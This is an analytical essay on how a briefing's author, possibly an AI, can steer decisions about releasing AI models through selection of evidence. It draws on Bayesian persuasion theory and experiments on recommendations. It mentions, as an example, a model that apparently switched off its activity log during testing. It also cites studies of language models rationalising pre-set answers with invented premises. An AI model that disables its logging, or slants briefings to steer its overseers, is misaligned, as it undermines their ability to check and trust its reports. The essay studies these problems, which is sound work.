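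### Imperfect briefings are not all equally slanted

One briefing can be less slanted than another, because authors can get closer to neutrality even if they never reach it. Dressel's *Inductive risk* formulates the ideal of value-free science as a matter of degree, so that scientists should avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible".

A trusting reader who sees eight reassuring findings and two worrying ones from the invented file becomes slightly overconfident. If the same reader sees two reassuring findings and eight worrying ones instead, they become almost certain that the model is unsafe.

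Real files have no agreed answer to compare with, but the four standards can still rule out some briefings. A briefing with ten reassuring findings and no worrying ones would be neither proportional nor balanced. It would also fail on relevance if any omitted finding could change the decision, and a decision-maker who wanted to understand the risks would not have picked that selection. If a model helped testers plan a serious attack, an author would need a very good reason to leave that out. Whether to include the log failures is less clear, and two careful authors could disagree.

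The premise that no briefing is *the* neutral one is therefore true in a modest sense. Several briefings of a file may be defensible, and in a close case they can lead to different decisions. An author could defend choosing six reassuring findings and four worrying ones because that matches the file's proportions, or seven and three because that brings a trusting reader to the file's 94%. That reader refuses the model after the first briefing and approves it after the second.

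The choice matters much less when the evidence is mostly one-sided. If the file had 18 reassuring findings and two worrying ones, even the least favourable selection of ten would contain eight reassuring findings. The trusting reader would still be 98.5% confident after reading that selection, and so would approve the model whichever ten the author chose.

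## How evidence can carry an unstated recommendation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an author can influence even a reader who makes none of the mistakes described so far, such as forgetting the missing findings or giving too much weight to the last one. The reader in the paper's model follows Bayes' rule, knows which decision the author wants and knows exactly how the author obtained the evidence. The author may not lie or hide a result, but can double the rate of approval just by choosing what to investigate.

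### A test designed to win approval

"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, but the same numbers can describe a decision about releasing AI models. Suppose that 30 of every 100 models that come up for approval are safe enough, and nobody can tell which ones without testing. The decision-maker approves a model if the probability that it is safe enough is at least 50%. That threshold suits someone who thinks an unsafe release is as bad as a safe one is good. The briefing's author, who wants as many approvals as possible, picks the test, explains how it works and reports the result truthfully.

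Without a test, the decision-maker refuses every model, because the 30% chance that a model is safe is below the 50% threshold for approval. With a perfect test, the decision-maker would approve only the 30 safe models in every 100. The author can win more approvals with a lenient test that passes all 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A model that passes then has exactly a 50% chance of being safe, so the decision-maker approves it. A model that fails is certainly unsafe, so the decision-maker refuses it. The decision-maker therefore approves 60 models in 100, despite knowing that only 30 are safe and that the author chose the test to win approvals.

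Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a reader exactly on the threshold does what the author wants. Without that assumption, the author can make the test very slightly stricter and get just under 60 approvals.

The decision-maker correctly believes that half of the models that pass are safe, so nobody has deceived them. Their beliefs are also right on average. They assign a 50% chance of being safe to the 60 models that pass and 0% to the 40 that fail, which averages 30%, the true share of safe models. Bayes' rule guarantees this average for any test, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an author who chooses the test can produce any distribution of beliefs with this average.

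The lenient test still does not increase the number of correct decisions. Refusing every model would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the test, the decision-maker correctly approves 30 models and correctly refuses 40, which is also 70. With a perfect test, all 100 decisions would have been correct, so the author's choice of test changed the decision on 30 unsafe models.

An author who can't choose which tests are run can still influence the decision by choosing in advance how to summarise the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools that give coarse grades and agencies that choose how to score hospitals. Both may know much more than they publish, but they have already settled on a rule for what to reveal. An AI that writes every briefing from the same published instructions would be in a similar position, if readers also knew how it applied them.

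The author has an advantage because the decision is yes or no. If the decision-maker instead released each model to a share of customers equal to the probability that it was safe, the average release would be 30% whatever the test, because those probabilities always average 30%. With a yes-or-no decision, a 50% probability is enough for approval, so the author tries to bring as many models as possible to exactly that threshold.

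### The most an author can achieve

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any starting probability and threshold. Let *p* be the share of models that are safe enough, *t* the approval threshold and *a* the share that the decision-maker approves. At least a fraction *t* of the approved models must be safe, or the decision-maker would refuse them. The approved safe models therefore make up at least *a* × *t* of all models, and they can't make up more than *p*:

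*a* × *t* ≤ *p*, so *a* ≤ *p* / *t*

An author reaches this ceiling with a test that passes every safe model and as many unsafe ones as the threshold allows. The formula applies when *p* is below *t*, since otherwise the decision-maker would approve everything without a test. With 30 safe models in 100, it gives these results:

| Approval threshold | Most approvals per 100 models | Unsafe models among them |
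|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 70% | 42.9 | 12.9 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 30.3 | 0.3 |

At a 90% threshold, the author's test can pass only one in 21 unsafe models, so a strict standard leaves the author little room to steer the reader towards approval. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with this reader would serve the author better, so even an author who is free to hide results or lie can do no better.

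A strict standard gives no such protection against an author who prefers refusal. Suppose that 95 of 100 models are safe enough and the threshold is 90%. Without further evidence, the decision-maker would approve them all. But a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify refusal, so an author can get 50 models refused by using a test that fails all five unsafe models and 45 safe ones. The largest share that can be refused this way is (1 − *p*) / (1 − *t*), where *p* is the share of models that are safe enough and *t* is the threshold. Here it is 5/10, or 50%. An overcautious author could thus block almost half of the safe models, even though the decision-maker would be acting reasonably each time.

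### Replacing the evidence with a recommendation

Proposition 1 of the paper connects this theory to evidence-only briefings by showing that an author can achieve the same outcomes with evidence as with recommendations that the reader is willing to follow.

The proof is short, and an invented test with three possible results illustrates it:

| Test result | Models per 100 | Safe models among them | Probability of safety |
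|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Fair | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Weak | 70 | 6 | 9% |

A decision-maker with a 50% threshold approves after a strong or fair result. Suppose the author writes only "approve" in both cases and "refuse" after a weak result. The author writes "approve" for 30 models, 24 of which are safe. A decision-maker who reads only "approve" therefore sees an 80% probability that the model is safe, and approves the same 30 models as before. Whenever approval is the best decision after each of several results, it is also best for someone who knows only that one of them occurred.

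If a company forbids the author to write "approve", the author can report a test that has only two results, and "passed" leads to the same decisions as "approve" did. The lenient test in the first example works this way. Its result is an implied recommendation, although the author could truthfully describe it as a finding.

Removing the recommendation therefore doesn't reduce the author's influence on this ideal reader, as long as the author still chooses the evidence. If someone else fixed the tests and the report's format in advance, the author would have little left to choose, with or without a recommendation.

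Even a perfectly rational reader can lose information when a briefing omits the recommendation. When the ten findings in the six-and-four briefing from the invented file are drawn at random, a reader who needs 90% confidence to approve rightly reaches only 80% and refuses. If an honest author with the same threshold has read the whole file and adds "approve", the reader learns that the file contains at least 12 reassuring findings, since 11 would give odds of only 4 to 1. The reader then approves, as the full file warrants. This works only if the reader trusts the author to apply that threshold.

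### True statements without a promise

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's setup, the author settles on a test, or a rule for summarising, before seeing the results. Someone who writes a briefing usually reads the file first and then decides what to include. If a model could only be safe or unsafe, this freedom would ruin the author's plan. An author who knew that a model was unsafe would use the wording that wins approval every time, instead of 3/7 of the time. The decision-maker would realise this, learn nothing from that wording and refuse approval.

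Titova (2022), in a draft of *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, showed that the plan works again if safety comes in degrees. Suppose each model has a safety score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and is safe enough if it scores at least 0.7. As before, 30% of models are safe enough, and the decision-maker approves a model if the probability that it is safe enough is at least 50%. The briefing's author knows the score and can make any true statement about it, precise or vague.

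Suppose the author writes "between 0.4 and 1" whenever that is true and "between 0 and 0.4" otherwise. The first range covers 60% of models, and half of those are safe, so the decision-maker approves them all. The author doesn't have to promise anything to get this result. If the score is above 0.4, the author already has approval and no reason to write something else. If it is below 0.4, writing "between 0.4 and 1" would be a lie. Unsafe models scoring between 0.4 and 0.7 are also approved, and they make up 3/7 of all unsafe models, the same fraction as in the lenient test.

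This is consistent with the unraveling argument because the incentives differ. Grossman's apple seller had a reason to state the exact number, since each additional apple raised the price. An author with a score of 0.95 gains nothing by distinguishing it from a score of 0.5, because approval is the best outcome either score can get.

The outcome still depends on how sceptical the decision-maker is. If the decision-maker refuses whenever a statement leaves room for a score below 0.7, an author whose model scores 0.8 has to rule that out, and approvals fall to the 30% that deserve them. Titova shows that this is also a stable outcome of the game, and the worst one for the author. A decision-maker can try to get this outcome by asking "Is the score at least 0.7?" and treating a vague answer as a no. Most safety files don't contain a single, clear-cut score, but the decision-maker can ask the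 same kind of question about any fact that the author knows and can prove.

Titova and Zhang (2025) prove that a briefing's author can achieve maximum influence over any yes-or-no decision using only true statements, provided the facts vary continuously. If the number of possible situations is limited, the author can get close to that maximum as long as no single situation is very likely. When the reader has three or more options, the author can reach the maximum only in some cases.

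An author may also hide how many tests there were. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies an author who tests in private and shows only chosen results to a reader who doesn't know how many tests the author could run. In one example, a product has a 50% chance of being good and the buyer will buy only if that chance is at least 75%, so the author can secure a sale at most two times in three (0.5/0.75). The author repeats the same test as often as possible and shows a single pass if there is one. The author can run one test half of the time, two a quarter of the time, three an eighth of the time and so on. Each test passes a good product every time and a bad product one time in five.

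Taken at face value, a single pass would mean an 83% probability that the product is good. But repeated testing gives a bad product more chances to pass, so a third of bad products pass at least once. The buyer allows for this, arrives at exactly 75% and buys. Good products and a third of the bad ones make up two-thirds of the total, so the author reaches the ceiling even though the buyer suspects hidden failures. Arieli and Stewart show that this outcome is possible under fairly general conditions, but they don't show that it is the only possible one.

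Hidden tests can backfire on the author when the decision has a middle option. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) gives an example that translates easily into refusing release when the probability that the model is safe is below 1/3, allowing a limited release between 1/3 and 2/3, and allowing a full release above that. If a public test leaves the probability at 1/2, the author is tempted to test again in private and show the result only if it proves that the model is safe, which would turn a limited release into a full one. A reader who expects this becomes suspicious when no further result appears. If the reader is unsure enough about how many tests the author could run, the author can't reach the ceiling. The ordinary yes-or-no example doesn't have this problem, because an author who already has approval gains nothing from more tests.

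### Readers who know less than the theory assumes

The ceiling holds only if the decision-maker knows how the author produced the evidence. For example, the lenient test passes 3/7 of unsafe models, but a decision-maker with a 90% threshold might believe it passes only 1/21 of them. This decision-maker would think a model that passes is 90% likely to be safe, and would approve it. The author would get 60 approvals per 100 models, nearly twice the ceiling of 33, and half of the approved models would be unsafe. A reader with selection neglect makes a similar mistake about how the findings were selected.

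Kamenica and Gentzkow name several settings in which the assumption is reasonable. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling patients. Such rules don't always work. Dai and colleagues cite a count in which only about 41% of 4,209 trials legally required to report results met the one-year deadline. A safety briefing could include a line on how many attacks the testers tried and how they chose them. This would help the reader judge how lenient the test was, but it would take the space of a finding.

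The effect of evidence also depends on whether it is reported truthfully. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who commissions a study and can influence the report with some probability. Raising that probability can suddenly reduce the sender's payoff and can even benefit the reader.

A record of past decisions might reveal how lenient the tests were. Under the author's ideal test, every refused model is unsafe and the approved ones are only just safe enough on average. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2025) shows when a record of choices is consistent with this kind of influence by an unseen author. The method requires knowing how the choices varied with whether the models were actually safe, which is rarely possible for refused AI models.

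The theory also assumes that the author and the decision-maker start from the same probability. If the decision-maker starts at 10% instead of 30%, a pass on the lenient test raises the probability only to 21%, and the author gets no approvals. An optimistic decision-maker is easier to steer. Someone who starts at 45%, when only 30% of models are safe, would approve a model for passing a test that 9 in 11 unsafe models also pass. The author would then get 87 approvals in 100, above the ceiling of 60. An executive who already expects the company's models to be safe could be in this position.

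People don't update exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego found in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* that participants in laboratory games reacted to commitment broadly as the theory predicts, though some reactions differed in size from the prediction. Zhou found in *Essays in Strategic Communication and Information Design* that receivers responded less strongly than predicted, consistent with two known errors. One is conservatism, which means revising a belief too little. A reader who moved only halfway from 30% to 50% after a pass would stop at 40% and refuse. The other is base-rate neglect, which means ignoring the starting probability. A reader who treated safe and unsafe models as equally likely, when only 30% are safe, would put the probability after a pass at 70%. The errors push in opposite directions, so an author who planned for a reader who follows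 Bayes' rule could do better or worse than expected.

Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that persuasion can't leave a fully rational reader worse off on average, because the reader can always ignore the evidence. So if readers are systematically worse off than they would be with no evidence, they are probably making mistakes. Steering harms an ideal reader only by depriving them of the better evidence that the author could have provided.

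### Readers with knowledge or standards of their own

The equivalence between evidence and recommendations also assumes that the author knows how the reader will respond. The reader may have a stricter threshold than the author thinks, or may know something that isn't in the file. Detailed evidence can then be much more useful to the reader than a bare recommendation, and this is the best theoretical case for evidence-only briefings.

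Return to the test with strong, fair and weak results, and suppose that the decision-maker has confidential news of an incident at another company. The news is five times as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe, and independent of the test in the sense used earlier, so it divides the odds of safety by five:

| What the author reports | Probability of safety | Probability after the confidential news |
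|---|---|---|
| Strong result | 90% | 64% |
| Fair result | 75% | 38% |
| "Approve" (strong or fair) | 80% | 44% |

A decision-maker who has the confidential news and a 50% threshold approves after a strong result and refuses after a fair one, if they can see the results. If they see only "approve", they have to refuse every time, and so lose ten models, most of which are safe. A higher threshold has the same effect even without the confidential news. At 85%, a decision-maker would approve after a strong result but never on the word "approve" alone.

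The mathematician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that if one report is just another report with detail removed or noise added, every rational reader does at least as well with the original, whatever decision they face. A recommendation that depends only on the reported evidence is that evidence with detail removed. A decision-maker who has the detailed evidence and knows that one test was faulty can disregard its result, but one who sees only "approve" can't tell whether the author relied on that test.

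An author who doesn't know the reader's standards may also have to provide better evidence. Suppose the reader's threshold is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. The lenient test gets 60 approvals in 100 if the threshold is 50% and none if it is 90%, or 30 on average. The strict test, which passes only one unsafe model in 21, gets 33 in either case. The author therefore gets more approvals with the strict test, and even a reader with the low threshold gets more reliable evidence. This gives decision-makers a reason not to tell the author exactly how much evidence would satisfy them.

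The author might respond by asking about the reader's views and tailoring the evidence to them. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) shows that for a class of two-option decisions, a single test for all readers can achieve just as much. Its *Supplement* shows that with more options, tailoring can generally achieve more. A decision-maker who can also choose a limited release therefore has more reason to be careful about discussing priorities with the author beforehand.

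An evidence-only briefing still gives its author influence, because the reader's advantage comes from the detail and the author chooses which details to include. By Blackwell's result, the two-page briefing is a blurred version of the file, so it may omit a finding that the reader's private knowledge would have helped them interpret. The advantage of detail is also not a reason to leave out the recommendation, because a perfectly rational reader who receives the detailed results and the word "approve" can make every correction that the results allow, and can disregard the word if it adds nothing.

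## What changes when a recommendation is added or removed

The word "approve" may be harder for real people to ignore than for an ideal reader. Several experiments have compared people's decisions with and without a recommendation.

### How much evidence people require

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Misleading words could make an absent theme seem present. One group had no AI help. The others had help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Some of these participants could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation. The rest saw a yes-or-no recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations.

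To analyse the answers, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The hit rate, H, is the share of real themes that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false themes that they accept. The two measures are:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The sensitivity, d′, is higher for people who are better at telling real themes from false ones. The criterion, c, is higher for people who want more evidence before they say yes. Two invented readers show why the distinction matters:

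| Reader | Real themes accepted | False themes accepted | d′ | c | Correct answers if half the themes are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 76.5% |
| Lenient | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 | 76.5% |

Both readers are equally accurate, but the lenient one accepts almost twice as many false themes. If they were judging whether AI models are safe enough, the lenient reader would approve almost twice as many unsafe models.

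The recommendations made people more lenient. Compared with no help, the criterion was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation, 0.34 lower with an explained one, and 0.21 lower with a recommendation plus the exploration tools. It was 0.09 lower with evidence alone, which was not significant. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a test of accuracy alone would not have shown the change.

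The shifts were modest. Participants were very reluctant to say yes at baseline (criterion 1.16) and remained reluctant with a recommendation. For someone with a d′ of 1, lowering the criterion from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the hit rate from 25% to 37% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%. Some of the shift, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", may have been a useful correction because participants started out so cautious.

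Benk and Miller compared each group with the unaided group but did not report a direct test of recommendations against evidence alone. If the groups were of similar size, the standard error of such a comparison would be about 0.06, as in their other comparisons. The gap of 0.25 between an explained recommendation and evidence alone would then be far too large to attribute to chance, but the gap of 0.10 for a bare recommendation could be due to chance. The group that had both a recommendation and the exploration tools is the closest match to adding a recommendation to a briefing, and its gap of 0.12 is borderline.

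Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge did not predict their criterion. Benk and Miller infer that experts are just as susceptible to the shift, although they tested only laypeople. Participants also took longer to decide with evidence alone (48.5 seconds per decision) than with a bare recommendation (28.9 seconds).

### Evidence for and against each option

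The evidence-only group in that experiment tested an idea from Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are proposing and offers evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. In a survey at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

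Miller argues that most AI decision tools resemble Bluster. People ignore their recommendations or follow them blindly, and explanations don't help much because many people don't engage with them. Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, gives evidence for and against whichever option the person wants to consider. For example, a tool for diagnosing skin conditions might narrow seven diagnoses to three, then list the signs for and against the one the doctor selects. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

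A two-page briefing gives its reader less control than Prudence would, because the author has already chosen the evidence. Even Miller's diagnostic tool selects which three diagnoses to highlight. Miller intended evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions for which a person is accountable, and approving AI models fits that description well. But Miller also warned that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too.

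Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. An AI model calculated how strongly each feature of a house counted for or against a price class, using the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three classes without a prediction.

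The researchers measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the actual answer, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Outcome | Prediction and its evidence | Same evidence, prediction hidden | Evidence on all three classes, no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
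| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The purest test of removing a recommendation is to hide the prediction but keep its evidence. With the prediction hidden, people agreed with the model's mistakes about 20 percentage points less often, but they also rejected its correct answers 23 points more often, so their Brier scores hardly changed. This may be partly because they could not see which price class the evidence referred to. Performance improved significantly only when people saw evidence on all the options.

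That improvement also depended on how often the model was wrong. Le and colleagues chose 12 houses so that the model was wrong about six. If people had behaved the same way with a model that was wrong 10% of the time, they would have followed a mistake or rejected a correct answer in 23% of cases with the prediction, and in 27% with evidence on all three classes. The two rates would be equal if the model were wrong about 24% of the time. A company with a reliable author might therefore make more mistakes after removing the recommendation, though people might change how much they trust the author as it improves.

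Evidence can mislead people even without an explicit recommendation. In a follow-up where participants explained their answers, all the evidence on one expensive house favoured "medium" and counted strongly against "high", so the display implied a recommendation. All participants chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no gain from evidence alone. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. They saw 20 characteristics of each individual, such as age, education and part-time work, and earned more for better estimates. Afterwards they described how they had decided:

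| AI help | Brier score | Characteristics named in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 3.08 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 2.01 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 1.69 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 1.89 |
| Evidence only, shown on request | 0.230 | 1.59 |

The differences in Brier scores were not significant. With 62 to 91 people in each group and four estimates per person, the experiment could have missed a small gain. Its model was not much better than the participants, and its task was less subjective than guessing house prices. In the group that had to request the evidence, only 63% of participants opened it in every round.

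In their free-text answers, people with any kind of AI help, including evidence alone, named significantly fewer characteristics than people without it. Kornowicz suggests that participants left some of the thinking to the AI. Free-text answers are a rough measure of thinking, since someone might write "I looked at the AI's arguments" and leave out the details, though that would also be a sign of relying on the AI.

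### Recommendations to doctors

Experts in a hurry may benefit from a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians to decide under time pressure whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. When clinicians saw a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high as with no AI help (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70), although one recommendation in four was wrong. With the summary alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high as with no AI help (0.79 to 1.98). That increase could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two kinds of help.

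The recommendation may explain only part of this group's higher accuracy. It appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already answered, and only 15 answers changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation appeared. Answers clinicians settled on before it appeared were also more accurate in this group, at 64% compared with 55% for the summary alone. When Mastrianni and colleagues asked for comments, one surgical resident expected the summaries to be "pretty objective", while another warned that they could emphasise the wrong information.

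*Do clinicians want recommendations?* (Neumann, Alonso-Coello and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger trial, which surveyed 496 clinicians in ten countries and gave them more time and weaker evidence. Each clinician considered two treatments, one with an evidence summary alone and one with a summary and a recommendation. The recommendations used GRADE, a system for rating how certain the evidence is and how strong a recommendation should be. All the evidence was of low or very low certainty.

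The clinicians had trouble understanding the summaries. The researchers asked four questions about each one, such as how large the treatment's effect was. Depending on the group, between 25% and 57% of clinicians answered all four correctly, and fewer than half did in seven of the eight groups. Recommendations did not improve their understanding, and for compression stockings on long flights, clinicians who saw one understood the evidence less well (44% compared with 57%). More than 80% nevertheless wanted recommendations alongside the evidence. The low scores are a problem for the argument that people without a recommendation judge the evidence for themselves, because they may be judging evidence they have misread.

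The recommendations changed what the clinicians intended to do. Among those who saw a strong recommendation for oseltamivir, an antiviral drug, 79% would give it to a patient with bird flu, compared with 54% of those who saw only the evidence. A strong recommendation against aspirin for people with a blood-clotting disorder but no symptoms raised the share who would withhold it from 85% to 91%. Neumann and colleagues describe these decisions as more appropriate, but they judged appropriateness by the guideline panel's own view. Several of the researchers belong to the group that develops GRADE.

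The oseltamivir recommendation came with facts and value judgments that were not in the evidence summary. Schünemann's presentation of the trial, *Do clinicians want recommendations?*, gives the wording of both texts. The evidence summary reported that nobody had tested the drug in a clinical trial on bird flu patients, but that it had reduced pneumonia in patients with seasonal flu. The remarks accompanying the recommendation added that bird flu kills a high proportion of patients, that no effective alternative drug was known, and that the panel cared much more about preventing deaths than about side effects, drug resistance or cost. Some of the 25-point difference may therefore come from these remarks rather than from the instruction itself. An evidence-only briefing could include the added facts but would leave the value judgments to the reader.

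Even with that caveat, a recommendation seems to have an effect beyond that of the evidence accompanying it. In Le and colleagues' experiment, hiding the model's prediction reduced agreement with it by 20 points or more while the evidence stayed the same. Leaving out a recommendation therefore removes some of the author's influence, although in theory evidence alone could lead an ideal reader to the same decision. One reason may be that real readers use a recommendation as a substitute for the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people agreed with an AI's advice in 64% of trials where they reported not using the evidence and 50% of trials where they reported using it. However, they chose when to use the evidence, and may have done so mainly when they already doubted the advice.

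### The missing experiment

None of these experiments shows how much influence remains in a slanted briefing after its recommendation has gone. That would take a factorial experiment, one that varies two things at once. Some readers would get a fair selection from a file and others a slanted one, and half of each group would also see the word "approve". Here is one pattern it might find, with invented approval rates:

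| Briefing | Fair selection | Slanted selection |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 40% | 60% |
| With "approve" | 55% | 75% |

Suppose a slanted briefing gets 75% approval with a recommendation and 60% without it, while a fair selection of evidence without a recommendation gets 40%. Removing the recommendation from the slanted briefing would eliminate 15 of the 35 percentage points of influence and leave the 20 that come from the slanted selection. If the slanted briefing instead got 75% approval with or without the recommendation, removing it would have no effect. If approval were 80% without the recommendation and 75% with it, the recommendation would have made readers more wary.

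Experiments that add or remove a recommendation do not change how fair the evidence is. Xu and colleagues varied the slant of AI summaries but did not add or remove a recommendation. No published experiment appears to have tested all four combinations, with fair and unfair evidence each presented with and without a recommendation.

The closest example is from American criminal law, which has an evidence-only rule for some experts. After a jury found John Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity for shooting President Reagan, Congress changed the rules of evidence in 1984 so that psychiatrists could no longer tell a jury whether they thought a defendant was insane (Goldstein, 1989). *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony* quotes the American Psychiatric Association's reasoning that psychiatrists are experts in medicine, not the law, and should present and explain medical findings.

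Rogers and Ewing (1989), in *Ultimate Opinion Prescriptions*, called such rules a "cosmetic fix" that would not achieve its purpose and would obscure more substantive problems. Fulero and Finkel (1991), in *Barring Ultimate Issue Testimony*, tested the rule with ten versions of an insanity case. Experts testified for the defence, the prosecution, both or neither. When experts testified, they gave only a diagnosis, also discussed matters just short of the conclusion, or stated the conclusion itself.

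How close the experts came to stating a conclusion did not affect the pattern of verdicts. Fulero and Finkel found signs that jurors inferred conclusions the experts had not stated, or mistakenly remembered hearing them. If readers of safety briefings did the same, deleting a stated recommendation would change very little, because an implied one would work as well.

The mock trials still differ from the missing experiment because jurors know which side an expert is testifying for, so they can guess the conclusion and discount it. The reader of a safety briefing may not know that its author favors one side. Changing the side an expert testifies for also differs from making two selections of evidence from the same file. And finding no effect in one experiment doesn't rule out a small effect.

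### How recommending might affect the author

In all these experiments, readers saw the same evidence with or without a recommendation. In practice, the same author usually writes up the evidence and the recommendation, and being asked for a recommendation might change which findings the author selects. An author who has to recommend approval may start collecting reasons to approve. If so, an evidence-only format would make the selection fairer, a benefit that none of these experiments could detect.

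People who lean towards one option tend to interpret new information as more favourable to it than it is, which psychologists call *predecisional distortion*. In *The distortion of information during decisions*, Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996) gave some participants a reason to prefer one option before they began, and these participants distorted later information in its favour. Participants without an initial preference did the same once they had begun to favour an option. Both distortions were larger than the one that followed a final decision, when people might want to justify their choice.

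The size of the distortion varies. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* cites average distortions of 0.43 points on a nine-point scale when people chose between two real wines, and 1.37 points when salespeople chose between two hypothetical restaurants. Approving or refusing a model usually means judging one option. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) extended the research to that situation in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*. They expected people to form an early assessment and interpret later information to fit it.

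Professional experience offers limited protection against distorting information. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* reports substantial distortion in both professions, and only slightly less when the decisions came from people's own line of work. Auditors distorted information less than salespeople did. Holding people accountable for their decisions reduced distortion somewhat among salespeople but not at all among auditors, so holding an author accountable for a briefing may not make it more balanced.

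These studies measured how people interpret information, but a briefing's author also has to choose what to include. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three studies in which a prior preference had no effect on which information people chose to look at, but did bias how they evaluated it. Most said they aimed for a balance of positive and negative information. Even after a balanced search, this bias could affect what goes into a briefing, because the author reads the findings before choosing among them. An author who leans towards approval and sees a worrying result as minor could easily leave it out.

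Distortion can also begin when nobody has asked for a recommendation. Participants in Russo and colleagues' experiment who started with no preference soon developed one, and an author who reads a long safety file probably will too. A request for a recommendation might strengthen that leaning, or it might make the author stop and examine it. The studies can't show which is more likely, because the participants were deciding for themselves rather than writing for someone else.

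Language models can also fit their reasons to an answer. According to *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning, and researchers can read that answer from the model's internal activity. When the researchers altered this activity to push a model towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false premises to support it, or gave reasons that did not lead to it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes similar behaviour without this interference, with some models changing the facts they cited between two variants of a question in ways that supported the answer they were already biased towards.

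*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tests this more directly with fact-checking models that can fill in text in any order. The researchers fixed a wrong verdict in advance and had the model write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In 37%, the model defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic, and in 13% it invented facts not in the evidence. Fixing the verdict first therefore often corrupted the model's reasons, but in many cases it did not.

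Asking for a recommendation constrains a model much less than giving it a fixed wrong verdict, because the model can still choose the right one. The tests also concern reasoning about questions with a correct answer, not selecting findings for a reader. Still, they suggest that omitting the request for a recommendation might not prevent one-sided selection, since a model could settle on an answer anyway without stating it.

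A company could use its own files to test whether requesting a recommendation makes a briefing's selection of findings more one-sided. It would ask the same model for many briefings of one file, half of them with a recommendation. It would then remove the recommendations and have people who did not know which briefings had included one count the reassuring and worrying findings. If requesting a recommendation does make the selection more one-sided, the briefings written with one should lean further towards approval or refusal. If the model's leaning forms while it reads the file, both sets should lean about equally.

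## Whether stated or unstated influence is easier to check

Checking an author's influence takes four abilities. Someone has to notice the influence, attribute it to the author, test it against the file and eventually score it against what happened. An author who writes "approve" may get the same decision as one who leaves out the three runs in which a model seemed to switch off its activity log. But they leave a checker with very different material:

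| Ability | The author writes "approve" | The author leaves out the log failures |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Every reader sees the word | Only someone who knows the file sees the gap |
| Attribute | The opinion is plainly the author's | Decision-makers may think they reached the conclusion alone |
| Test against the file | Does the whole file support approval? | Would the missing finding have changed the decision? |
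| Score against outcomes | Compare the recommendations with later incidents | The author made no prediction to compare |

The recommendation is clearly easier to notice and attribute. Its advantage in testing is smaller, because testing either a recommendation or an evidence-only briefing requires the file, and a bare "approve" also leaves the threshold unstated. The 94% probability in the invented file supports approval if the threshold is 90% and refusal if it is 95%. A critic who disagrees with "approve" can't tell whether the author misread the evidence or tolerates more risk. A recommendation is much easier to test when its author states both a probability and a threshold.

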